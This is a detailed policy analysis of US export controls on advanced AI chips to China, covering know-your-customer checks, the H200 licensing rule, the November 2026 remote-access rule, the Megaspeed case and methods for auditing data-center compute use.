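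Under BIS's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*, applicants also needed a good record or a credible plan in three areas: securing large data centers, complying with US export law and respecting human rights. Such a record can help identify a responsible operator, but the operator's customers might still misuse the chips.

Companies never had to follow most of these rules. Exporters were to start complying on May 15, 2025, and approved data centers were to meet the basic security obligations from January 15, 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

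But the text stayed in the regulations for another year and a half, and the guidelines for universal and national status were still there in August 2026. As Morrison Foerster points out, companies could not be sure which parts of the rule still applied.

### What remains after November 2026

BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026 through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that mainly concerns rented computing power. According to BIS, the earlier rule "has never been enforced." The new rule removes the worldwide license requirement and the "other regulatory changes" that came with it, and amends the part of the EAR that contains the VEU program.

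BIS's summary of the new rule does not mention VEU status, so its effect on the program takes some inference:

- The universal and national versions probably no longer exist, because the AI Diffusion Rule created them.
- The Data Center VEU of 2024 probably survives in something like its original form, because BIS created it three months earlier in a separate rule.
- The general program of 2007 should also survive, though it has lost its most prominent participants in China.

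There is some doubt about the first point because Morrison Foerster describes the rescission as covering "most" of the AI Diffusion Rule. But the firm identifies two retained provisions, an exception for companies that manufacture chips and a rule about foreign-made products, and neither is a version of VEU status.

The 2024 version could still be useful if it survives. Under the November 2026 rule, exporters need licenses to send advanced chips to most buyers in five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. Approval under the program would spare data centers there repeated license applications.

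It is less clear whether any data center has ever held the status. BIS said in 2024 that it would list each approved data center by name and location in the EAR, but there is no clear public evidence of an approval. The semiannual reports on computing use and the visits meant to detect both misuse and diversion may therefore never have been tried on a working data center.

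## What sellers must establish before a sale

The Validated End User program covers few buyers of AI chips, if any. For other sales, the seller has to find out who the buyer is, who owns it and how it plans to use the chips. This is called a know-your-customer (KYC) check. A seller is well placed to ask, because it negotiates the order and may service the equipment for years. But it also wants the sale, and most of what it learns about the buyer's plans comes from the buyer.

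### Lists, owners and red flags

Sellers start by comparing the buyer's name with government lists. Avellar and Grunewald recommend five: the Entity List, the Unverified List, BIS's lists of military end users and of people who have lost their export privileges, and the Treasury Department's sanctions lists. This check catches only buyers who trade under a listed name, and the real customer in the Cadence case used an unlisted one.

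Sellers can also check who owns the buyer. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the Affiliates Rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would extend Entity List restrictions to any foreign company in which organizations on the list own at least 50%, directly or indirectly. Stakes would be added together, so the restrictions would cover a buyer with two listed shareholders holding 30% and 25%. BIS published the rule in September 2025 but suspended it that November, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension through January 10, 2027. Until then, a seller who finds that the buyer's parent company is on the Entity List has good reason to ask questions but faces no automatic ban.

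BIS also publishes guidance on warning signs, which it calls red flags, such as an order that doesn't fit the buyer's needs or a configuration that wouldn't suit the stated location. A seller who notices a red flag has a duty to inquire. Sellers also must not "self-blind", for instance by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they plan to use the goods.

A signed promise from the buyer does not remove a red flag. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), a law firm's guide for exporters, warns that recent enforcement actions have shown that such promises are not enough when other evidence suggests they are false.

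Most sellers of AI chips collect little more than a buyer's name, address, date of incorporation, declared affiliations and financial statements. For high-risk sales, Avellar and Grunewald would have sellers also collect the names of directors and major shareholders, the address where the chips will run and the intended end use. Commercial platforms can search company records for hidden links, but they can miss owners who are not in their data. Avellar and Grunewald rate these fuller checks as moderately effective and note that they work only before the sale.

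One proposal is to check that sellers vet their customers. A seller would file a report on each customer who bought more than a set number of chips, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would compare the reports with licenses and shipping records to find any that were missing. Accredited private auditors could do some of the reviewing. These reviews would expose a seller who skipped the vetting, but not one who vetted a customer properly and was deceived.

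The example firm could pass all of these checks. It is not on any list, its owners are civilians, and an order for 10,000 chips makes sense for a company with a large shopping site and a chatbot. The military institute is its customer, not its owner, so a search of shareholders would not find the connection.

### Liability after resale

Chips often pass through several companies before anyone installs them. Nvidia sells directly to some users, but it also sells to server builders such as Dell and Super Micro. These builders may sell to one of a few large distributors, which usually supply smaller resellers around the world. Each company deals with the next one in the chain, so the chipmaker may know nothing about the final user.

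A maker that does not know of a planned diversion is not liable for it, but a foreign reseller is. BIS can fine the reseller on its own authority, but a criminal case requires the Justice Department to indict someone and then have them arrested or extradited, which is unlikely if they are in China.

An auditor could trace a sample of chips by comparing the license and invoice with the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill and the warehouse's receipts. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method's effectiveness as low. Companies can forge documents, and following every resale would require records from many firms in many countries. They think the method would be most useful for confirming that American companies are not selling directly to banned customers.

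### The January 2026 rule for H200-class chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to presume that it should deny applications to sell advanced AI chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15, relaxed this policy for some chips. BIS now reviews applications case by case if a chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify for this review.

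Only direct exports from the United States get this treatment. Nvidia's H200 is made in Taiwan, so chips bound for China must first enter the United States, where they incur a 25% tariff and a laboratory tests them. BIS still applies a presumption of denial to requests to resell the chips within China.

To qualify, the seller must certify a list of conditions. BIS promises to "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of the certifications but does not specify how. This table's last column therefore lists evidence that could expose a false statement, whether or not BIS can obtain it.

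| Condition | Does it bear on end use? | Who vouches for it | What could expose a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No military, military-intelligence or weapons use or user | Yes | The seller, relying largely on the buyer | The buyer's contracts and computing records, an informant, or intelligence |
| KYC procedures to keep out banned remote users | Partly, if others can use the chips remotely | The buyer, through the seller | An audit of customer files |
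| List of certain remote users | Partly, if the buyer rents out chips | The buyer, through the seller | Billing and login records |
| Limits on sharing trained models | Yes, if the buyer or end user rents out chips | The buyer and its customers, through the seller | A copy of the model in a banned user's hands |
| Physical security at the buyer's site | Very little | The seller, relying on the buyer | A site visit |
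| Laboratory test in the United States | No | An independent laboratory | A second test |
| Exports of no more than 50% of US shipments | No | The seller | Export filings and domestic sales records |
| No delay to US orders or loss of factory capacity | No | The seller | Complaints from US customers, or factory records |

The certification against military use matches the ban most closely. It covers the chips' intended use, the buyer and anyone with remote access. But the seller makes it when applying for the license and can't observe any of these after delivery. If the example firm accepted the military institute's contract a year later, the certification would still have been true when the seller made it. If the firm already had the contract and hid it, the certification would be false, but the seller might have no way of knowing.

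The KYC requirements cover outsiders who use the chips over a network. BIS calls for "rigorous" procedures in its introduction to the rule, but the binding text only requires the seller to obtain a description of them from the buyer and pass it on. The description doesn't show that anyone follows the procedures. Even a conscientious buyer could meet this condition and still do military work, because the example firm's own engineers train the model and the institute never logs in.

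The seller must also name the intended remote users who will rent computing power and are located in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in one of those places. An auditor could compare this list with a cloud provider's bills to find missing customers. But if a military institute rents through a contractor with a civilian name, the contractor's name could appear on both, and the auditor would find no discrepancy. The list also describes plans at the time of the application, before the provider has signed up all its customers.

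The limits on trained models are the most ambitious part of the rule. If the buyer or end user rents out computing power, the seller must verify that neither the buyer nor its cloud customers will, without BIS's permission, give the weights of a model trained on these chips to an end user not disclosed on the license. They also must not give military users remote access to such a model, even indirectly.

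These limits are also extremely hard to enforce. Several Chinese companies publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and on a literal reading, publishing a model trained on the licensed chips would break the promise. That breach would be public, but a private transfer would be much harder to discover. The limits would not apply to the example firm, because it does not rent out its chips, but the general certification against military use still would.

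The laboratory test is the only condition that an independent party must verify. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, test the chips there and have no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee. It chooses a representative sample from each shipment and confirms that computing power, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the speed of links to other chips do not exceed the figures in the application. In its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security described the test as verifying "performance and security," but the rule specifies only performance measurements.

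Because the test takes place before the chip reaches the buyer, it can show that the chip is more powerful than the license allows but provides no evidence of military use. BIS therefore requires the strongest evidence for the chip's specifications, which the manufacturer already knows, and accepts the buyer's account of how it will use the chip.

For each type of chip, the volume cap limits the total computing power exported to China and Macau to half of what the seller has shipped to American customers. A seller that has shipped 1 million H200s in the United States can export 500,000, which would give China one third of the combined total. The cap limits how much computing power could go to military work, but 500,000 chips would be enough for 50 companies the size of the example firm.

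BIS expected the rule to bring about 100 more applications a year and estimated the added paperwork at 17 minutes each, or 28.3 hours in total. That can only be the time needed to complete the form, since investigating the customers of a large Chinese technology company would take far longer. The rule does not require the buyer to report on its computing after delivery, but BIS can add conditions to individual licenses, and Nvidia has described its approvals as "subject to strict conditions and limited volumes."

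### Approvals, deliveries and Chinese restrictions

The best figures on how BIS applied the policy come from Congress. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (November 2026) disclosed that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. The committee also said that Nvidia had proposed to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" for some sales. This allegation about the companies in the applications is not evidence that they smuggled these chips.

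BIS granted the approvals from December 2025 through May 2026, and four of the buyers are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. These chips make up about 31% of the total. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said the figure "calls into question" whether the Commerce Department had conducted a serious security review.

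His criticism has some force, but some of the buyers joined the Pentagon's list only after BIS had approved their licenses, as Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) noted. Alibaba and Baidu were added afterward, but Tencent was already on the list. A listing is also not a finding that a company is a military end user under the EAR, and the January rule does not bar companies just for being listed. Still, a seller or official who saw Tencent's name on the list had an obvious reason to ask more questions, and the public record does not show what they asked.

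The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals. Faster reviews could still be sound, but they would leave less time to investigate buyers' customers.

Far fewer chips reached Chinese data centers than BIS approved. In May 2026, Reuters reported that about 10 companies had permission but had received no chips. Kessler told Congress in July that there had been "very few" shipments. By August 19, ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

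*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the Chinese government approved H200 imports case by case and required companies to keep most of their US-licensed allowance outside the mainland. In early November, around 600,000 H200s were reportedly sitting in Hong Kong. BIS could normally treat long storage as a sign of diversion, but here Beijing's policy offers an innocent explanation.

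On November 17, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive at the time, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips to China after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She gave no reason. The sales figure is hard to reconcile with the reported stock of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, because it would put the price at only $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of an H200's price. Nvidia may have recorded some of the sales in other quarters, or the estimate of the stock may be wrong.

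As of early December 2026, no public account of these sales reports that an approved buyer used its H200s for military work, or that US officials checked and found only civilian work. Buyers had by then held their first large deliveries for only a few months, so the absence of a reported violation is weak evidence that the certifications were true.

### Headquarters and the May 2026 guidance

A Chinese company can also try to buy chips for a data center in another country. BIS began requiring a license for such sales in November 2023, and in January 2025 it moved part of that requirement into the same section of the EAR as the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement. When BIS announced four months later that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, exporters asked whether the older requirement had lapsed too.

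A seller needs a license if the buyer, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters in China, Macau or another Country Group D:5 country. BIS guidance issued on May 31, 2026 did not require legitimate data centers to stop using chips they already had.

A seller can establish where a company is headquartered more easily than how it will use the chips, because company registries and annual reports usually identify the parent. A license requirement based on headquarters prevents a Chinese company from avoiding a license by ordering through its own subsidiary in Singapore, but it does not establish what the subsidiary would do with the chips.

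The January rule treats a Chinese company's foreign sites more strictly than its domestic ones. BIS reviews H200 sales to a site in China case by case but presumes denial for the same chips going to the company's data center in Malaysia. If inspectors can get into a Malaysian data center more easily than a Chinese one, the rule favors the sites that are harder to verify. Beijing wants companies to keep most of their chips off the mainland. Hong Kong fits both governments' rules because it is off the mainland but the United States treats it as part of China, which may help explain why so many chips were there.

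### Chip sales to the Gulf

The United States has set different terms for Gulf companies. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42, an Emirati AI company, and Humain, a Saudi one, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which are more advanced than the H200. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements. Ongoing reports could reveal changes that a certification before the sale would miss, although their value depends on what the companies must disclose and whether anyone checks it.

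In September 2026, Avellar and Grunewald reported that G42 was also developing what it calls an assurance framework for Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on AI and chip supply chains. They wrote that the framework is meant to make the end use of computing power transparent, which goes beyond securing the chips against theft or resale. But if the operator supplies the information, the framework will have the same weakness as the reports required of Validated End Users. An outside auditor would need to compare G42's statements with its contracts, bills and computing records.

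### Comparing declared use with line of business

A seller can also check whether the customer's stated plans make sense for its business. In the version Avellar and Grunewald describe, the customer declares its line of business, the computing work it plans to do and where it will run the chips. An auditor with local knowledge then compares the declaration with company registrations, annual reports and financial statements. A small biology laboratory, for example, would need to explain why it wanted an unusually large amount of computing power.

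This check can expose a crude front company, such as the single-employee suppliers that WireScreen found, but a more careful buyer could get past it by setting up or acquiring a company that plausibly needs thousands of chips. Avellar and Grunewald therefore think the check is best used for customers in places with little risk of diversion, or as one of several checks.

A firm with both civilian and military work can justify its chip purchases with a real business. The example firm runs a shopping site, which its annual report would confirm. An auditor might try to calculate how many chips the civilian business needs, but the estimate would have to be very precise to reveal chips used elsewhere. If sales and chatbot traffic suggested a need for 8,000 to 12,000 chips, the firm's 10,000 would look reasonable, and nothing would point to the 1,000 it uses for the institute.

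It would be more useful to look for the firm's military customers. One place to search is Chinese procurement records, which have already revealed the computing company Paratera's contract with the PLA. Such a contract would be a red flag however much civilian business the firm did. The search would miss secret contracts and work done through intermediaries, and it would not show which chips the firm used.

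Sellers might not need to know which chips a buyer would put to military use if BIS took the strict view that one military contract makes the whole company a military end user. On the looser view, BIS could approve chips for the civilian business, and someone would then have to check that they stayed in that business.

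## Rented computing power and the November 2026 rule

When a company rents chips from a cloud provider, the provider is the buyer, so the chip's seller has no occasion to ask about the renter's plans. The provider may keep the chips for years while its customers change. Until November 2026, US export rules mainly covered the provider's purchase, not its rentals.

### Why renting was not an export

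The EAR regulate items, meaning goods, software and technology. A company exports an item by sending it abroad, but a provider that rents out a chip sends the customer no item. The customer uploads data and a program, the chip runs the program, and the customer downloads the result.

BIS accepted this reasoning in January 2009. It advised that supplying computing capacity through grid or cloud computing was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a guide by the law firm Wiley Rein. BIS also took the view that a company was not exporting software by letting foreigners use it on an American server, provided that they could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

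This gap became much larger after October 2022. A Chinese company could not buy an H100 without a license, which BIS would presumptively refuse, but it could usually rent the same chip in Malaysia without anyone applying for one.

### Earlier attempts to control access

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do, and to make their foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have had to report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. Trade groups objected to the cost and the loss of privacy, and warned that customers would move to foreign providers the rule didn't cover. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the order behind the AI reporting requirement, and there is no clear public sign that Commerce finalized the rest.

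The proposal would have given the government a record of who was training large models through American providers. It would have been less useful against a firm like the example company, which could have passed an identity check under its own name.

BIS tried another approach on May 13, 2025, the day it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. In a policy statement, it warned that existing bans on helping with weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence could apply to AI training. An exporter might need a license to ship chips to a foreign cloud provider if it knew that the provider would train a model for a company headquartered in China or another D:5 country, and that the model would serve one of those purposes. The warning also covered providers that switched chips they already owned to such training, and Americans who supported it.

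This statement came closest of all the rental measures to banning the training of military models, because it depended on what the model was for. But it applied only to people who knew the purpose, and a provider that rents out machines by the hour often doesn't know it. It also left out much ordinary military work. A model that planned an army's deliveries of food and fuel would probably not count as a weapon of mass destruction or military intelligence.

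The Remote Access Security Act would change the underlying law to let the Commerce Department control foreigners' access to American chips over a network, as it now controls shipments of the chips. The House of Representatives passed the bill by a large majority in January 2026, but it is not yet law. On December 4, 2026, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, still listed it among legislation "on the way."

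### Chinese customers in overseas data centers

In June 2025, The Wall Street Journal described how a Chinese AI company had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center to train a model. Four of the company's engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia that March, each with 15 hard drives in their luggage. The drives held about 4.8 petabytes of training data in total.

If each server had the usual eight chips, the company was renting about 2,400 chips, more than twice as many as the example firm uses for its military project. The customer carried almost all of its training data in luggage, so an auditor who measured network uploads would have missed it. The report is evidence that the company rented chips, but not that it used them for military work.

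The industry's reaction to the November 2026 rule suggests that such rentals had become a large business. Nanos and colleagues write that data center operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and that banks have paused loans for related projects. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or canceled since the rule came out, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary. Some of that disruption may come from the rule's new restrictions on shipping chips to Southeast Asia, so the figure doesn't measure Chinese rentals alone.

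Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies China's economy, modeled stricter controls in *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026). It estimates that under these controls, the United States would have 12 times as much AI computing power in 2027 as Chinese firms could use, instead of six times. The estimate assumes that chip smuggling, H200 licenses and unregulated renting all end, so it does not show the effect of ending that renting alone.

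Far less evidence exists about military customers renting computing power abroad. The military contract with Paratera was for computing time inside China, and the public record contains no comparable contract for an overseas data center. A military institute that rented abroad through a civilian contractor would not need to publish one.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company and Nvidia partner, is the best-known overseas provider under suspicion. Commerce began investigating it in 2024 and asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month, BIS agents carried out an end-use check at the company with Singaporean law enforcement officials and interviewed its chief executive.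 The statement does not give the result of the check.

Accounts of the case describe two kinds of conduct. The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that US authorities have been investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China. Rhodium Group says the company is under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. Moving the chips to China without a license would have been illegal, but renting them to Chinese companies from a data center outside China would generally have been legal at the time.

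An end-use check could reveal missing chips. But if Megaspeed was only renting its chips out, the officers would have needed customer files and billing records to find out who was using them.

On November 23, 2026, 17 months after the check, Commerce added Megaspeed and six linked companies to the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the rule does not state that any diversion occurred. Megaspeed says it runs a lawful business and complies with US export controls.

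The public evidence against the company is thin. Most of the detailed account comes from unnamed officials, and no charges or court filings are public, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), last updated on December 1. The New York Times, citing such officials, reported that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025 and that the case later moved to the Justice Department. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book." Whatever the reason for the delay, a data center can finish many training runs in 17 months, and an Entity List designation does not undo them.

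### Who needs a license now

The rule on remote access took effect on November 19, 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) collects public comments, which are due by January 19, 2027. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

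The rule controls the export and transfer of chips that will go into data centers providing a "significant volume" of computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another D:5 country. This approach is less direct than treating remote access as an export, which is how some summaries describe the rule. Wiley Rein concludes that the rule narrows the position BIS took in 2009 without overturning it entirely.

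Three groups need a license:

- exporters that know, when they ship chips, that the chips will go into such a data center, wherever it is
- owners and operators of overseas data centers that begin providing this much computing power to Chinese companies after the chips arrive
- data centers that were already doing so before the rule came out and want to continue

The last group has until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions." BIS will review applications case by case.

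A certification made before a sale can become outdated, and the license requirement for later changes addresses this weakness. If a Malaysian data center buys chips for local banks and rents them to a Chinese company two years later, it needs a license at that point. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even if the company holding the chips took no part in the original export. BIS still has to learn of the change to enforce the requirement.

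The test depends on where the customer is headquartered, not on whether the work is military. Either a Chinese hospital or a Chinese missile institute would trigger it by renting enough chips. This makes the rule easier to apply, but BIS will consider military use only when it reviews the application, and its officials will then depend largely on what the provider and its customer tell them.

BIS expects data centers and exporters to investigate their customers closely, including whether they have any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. The rule also covers indirect access, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it just by renting through a reseller in Singapore. But a reseller can hide its customer from the provider, just as a front company can hide the real buyer from a chip seller.

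A separate part of the rule requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this part if the exporter meets reporting requirements, which Stan describes as monthly. An American cloud company in Malaysia would still need a license to supply large amounts of computing power to a Chinese customer, because the exemption does not cover that requirement.

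These new licenses could help BIS choose sites for end-use checks. Many chips previously entered the five countries without a license, so BIS had no application listing who was buying them and where they would run. It can now ask for this information before shipment.

BIS has also threatened import restrictions and tighter chip controls against governments that tolerate evasion. In 2022, it similarly warned that it could add companies to the Entity List if their governments blocked inspections.

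### Applying the 12,000,000 threshold

A data center reaches a significant volume when it supplies more than 12,000,000 of aggregate TPP. The H200 and H100 each have a TPP of about 15,832, so 758 of either chip would just exceed the threshold. A chip with twice the TPP would reach it with half as many units.

Suppose the example firm rented 1,000 H200s in Malaysia for the military institute's model instead of using its own chips. The rented chips' aggregate TPP would be about a third over the threshold, and the provider would need a license.

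The firm might try to stay below the threshold by renting 500 chips at each of two sites. BIS counts "linked data centers" together to prevent this. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. To train one model at both sites, the firm would have to exchange results between them throughout the run, which would probably make the sites linked. The firm could train two smaller models, one at each site, without any such connection.

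The threshold could apply to each customer or to all of a data center's Chinese customers combined. In its explanation of the rule, BIS refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in another to "companies." Under a per-customer threshold, two front companies could each rent 600 chips from the same provider without a license. Under a combined threshold, a provider with several small and entirely civilian Chinese customers could need a license.

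Morrison Foerster, a law firm, suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power they supply to Chinese companies from the rest. Its concern is how computing power is totaled, but separation would also help auditors. They could more easily examine one block of machines with a known list of tenants than track Chinese customers' jobs across a data center where any chip may serve any customer.

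### The exemption for recommender systems

A recommender system predicts which product, video or post a person is most likely to choose. Developers train it on records of past clicks and purchases. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online retailers and social media companies, because it believes they do not pose the same threat to national security.

Exempting recommender systems is reasonable, because a model that predicts what shoppers will buy is of little use to a missile designer. But the exemption depends on what the chips are computing, and the same chips can train almost any other kind of model. The rest of the rule depends on who the customer is and how much capacity it rents, which contracts and invoices can largely establish.

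The exemption covers customers like the example firm. Suppose the firm rents 10,000 chips in Malaysia and tells the provider that it uses them all to rank products on its shopping site. If that is true, the provider does not need a license. But if the firm secretly uses 1,000 of the chips to train the institute's model, the provider does need one and may not know it.

Even the firm's honest uses would raise questions. Its chatbot is not a recommender system, so the provider would need a license if the chatbot used more than 757 of the chips. The firm might also train a language model to read product descriptions and pass the results to its recommender. One could argue that this training is part of the recommender system or that it is a separate, more worrying use, and the model could be useful to other customers, including military ones.

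An auditor trying to show that the chips trained nothing else could start by comparing their use with the firm's web traffic. A recommender's workload rises and falls with the number of shoppers, so heavy use at four in the morning would need an explanation. But the firm could plausibly say it was retraining the recommender on new purchases, which it has to do anyway and might well do at night.

The firm could also run the military project on chips that are idle at night. If half of the 10,000 chips were free for eight hours each night, they would supply 40,000 chip-hours, the same as about 1,667 chips running all day and more than the project needs. The firm could save the project's progress each morning and resume the next night, so it would not have to reserve any chips for the institute.

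An auditor could also estimate how many chips a recommender of that size needs from the number of page views and the computing each one requires. This could expose a small shop that rented 10,000 chips, but it would be hard to make the estimate accurate enough to notice a large retailer using a tenth of its capacity for something else. The firm could also inflate the estimate by designing a wasteful recommender or describing an efficient one as wasteful.

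Limiting what the customer can run would provide better evidence. The provider could operate the recommender on a separate group of machines, accept only click records from the customer and return only rankings. The customer could not then start another program on those machines. Large technology companies would probably resist, because they write their own recommenders, change them constantly and treat the details as trade secrets. Alternatively, the provider could let customers run their own programs and use technical tests to tell one kind of workload from another.

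### Counting the computing power supplied

An auditor can also check the total amount of computing. The number of operations that a group of chips performs is:

operations = peak rate × utilization × seconds × chips

The peak rate is the most operations a chip can perform per second. Utilization is the fraction of that rate a job really achieves, which is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. An H200's peak rate is about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. For 1,000 of them running for 30 days (2,592,000 seconds) at 40% utilization, the total is:

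989 × 10¹² × 0.40 × 2,592,000 × 1,000 ≈ 1.03 × 10²⁴

With 8-bit numbers the peak rate doubles, so an auditor also has to know which format the job used.

Training a model takes roughly six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word in the training text). About 10²⁴ operations would therefore be enough to train a model with 70 billion weights on 2.4 trillion tokens.

This total differs from the quantity in the November rule. TPP measures how fast the rented chips could work and leaves out how long the customer keeps them, so a patient customer can do the same training below the threshold:

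| H200s rented | Aggregate TPP | Above the threshold? | Days to do the same work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15.8 million | Yes | 30 |
| 757 | 11.98 million | No | 40 |
| 500 | 7.9 million | No | 60 |
| 100 | 1.6 million | No | 300 |

The table assumes that utilization stays at 40%. The example firm could rent 757 chips and finish the institute's model ten days later, and its provider would not need a license. The threshold is a greater obstacle to companies competing to train the largest models, because those models need far more than 10²⁴ operations and the companies cannot wait years for training to finish.

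For a full audit, the provider would first list its chips and the hours each was available. A data center with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. The auditor would use bills and job records to assign those hours to customers, and ask about any left over. American officials proposed much the same thing in 1975, when they wanted the Soviet travel agency Intourist to account each month for its IBM computers' time.

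Next, the auditor would compare each customer's hours with the models it said it had trained. If a customer had enough computing power for 10²⁵ operations but declared a model that needed only 10²³, it would have to explain the rest. This method is good at catching large discrepancies, such as an undeclared training run that used most of a data center for months.

It would have more trouble with the example firm. Suppose the firm trains civilian models on 9,000 chips at 40% utilization and the institute's model on the other 1,000. The firm could claim that the civilian training took all 10,000 chips at 36% utilization. The number of civilian operations would be the same, and 36% is not unusual. To catch the lie, the auditor would need each job's utilization measured by equipment that the firm could not alter.

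Small military jobs would be even harder to find. Adapting an existing 70-billion-weight model with a billion tokens of military text would take about 4 × 10²⁰ operations. One eight-chip server could do this in about a day and a half at the same utilization. The job would be 0.04% of the total in the worked example, too small for any realistic audit of totals to detect.

### What a cloud provider can see

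What a provider can learn about its customers depends on the service it sells. At one extreme, the customer rents whole machines and installs all its own software. The provider knows the account holder, the payments, the number of chips and the rental dates, and it can measure power draw and network traffic volume. It usually can't read the customer's programs or data, and many customers choose this service partly for that reason.

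At the other extreme, the provider runs the training software and the customer supplies the data. The provider can see the size of the model, the length of the run and the format of the data, and it may be able to open the files. Radar images of warships in those files would be much stronger evidence of military use than anything in an invoice. But a customer that wants to hide its work can choose the first kind of service, and even an honest customer may encrypt its data or forbid the provider to look at it.

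Neither service shows the provider who will receive the finished model. The provider can ask what the model is for and compare the answer with the size and timing of the job, but it would probably accept a plausible civilian answer.

Providers still hold useful evidence, particularly if investigators already suspect a customer. Login addresses, payment records and support requests might connect a civilian account to a military body. BIS could require providers to keep this information as a condition of a license. Someone outside the company would also have to compare it with bank records and network logs from time to time, since a provider that wants to keep a large customer has a reason not to check that customer carefully.

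### Objections from industry

Morrison Foerster objects that the rule contains "contestable assertions" about whether earlier deployments serving Chinese companies were lawful. Providers have a fair complaint if BIS punishes them for ordinary rentals that its published advice allowed. A provider that knew it was helping Chinese military intelligence has a weaker complaint, because BIS had warned in May 2025 that existing bans could apply.

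The law firm also advises companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds linked sites together. An operator with data centers in several countries must decide whether ordinary connections between them make them one site. A narrower definition of linked sites would reduce that burden but also make it easier to divide up a large rental.

A broader objection is that restrictions weaken American influence over China's AI industry. According to Rhodium Group, Jensen Huang and others argue that tighter controls speed up China's self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American computing power. Supporters of strict controls answer that the American lead in computing power matters most for a limited time, and that renting out computing power gives that lead away. Verification alone cannot settle this dispute, which depends on how quickly China can make good chips and how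 much a temporary lead is worth.

Renting does have an advantage for verification, because the chips stay outside China, where American officials may be able to inspect them, and the provider can cut off a customer at any time. The rule could reduce that advantage. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis forecasts that Chinese laboratories may now train their models at home and use overseas data centers only to run them. If so, more training would take place where American officials have the least access, although Chinese developers would have fewer of the best chips to train on.

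Nanos and colleagues point out that, under the rule, Chinese companies can still legally build data centers in the United States and use the American chips in them from abroad. Those chips are never exported, so a rule about exports does not cover them. The Remote Access Security Act could allow BIS to regulate such access directly.

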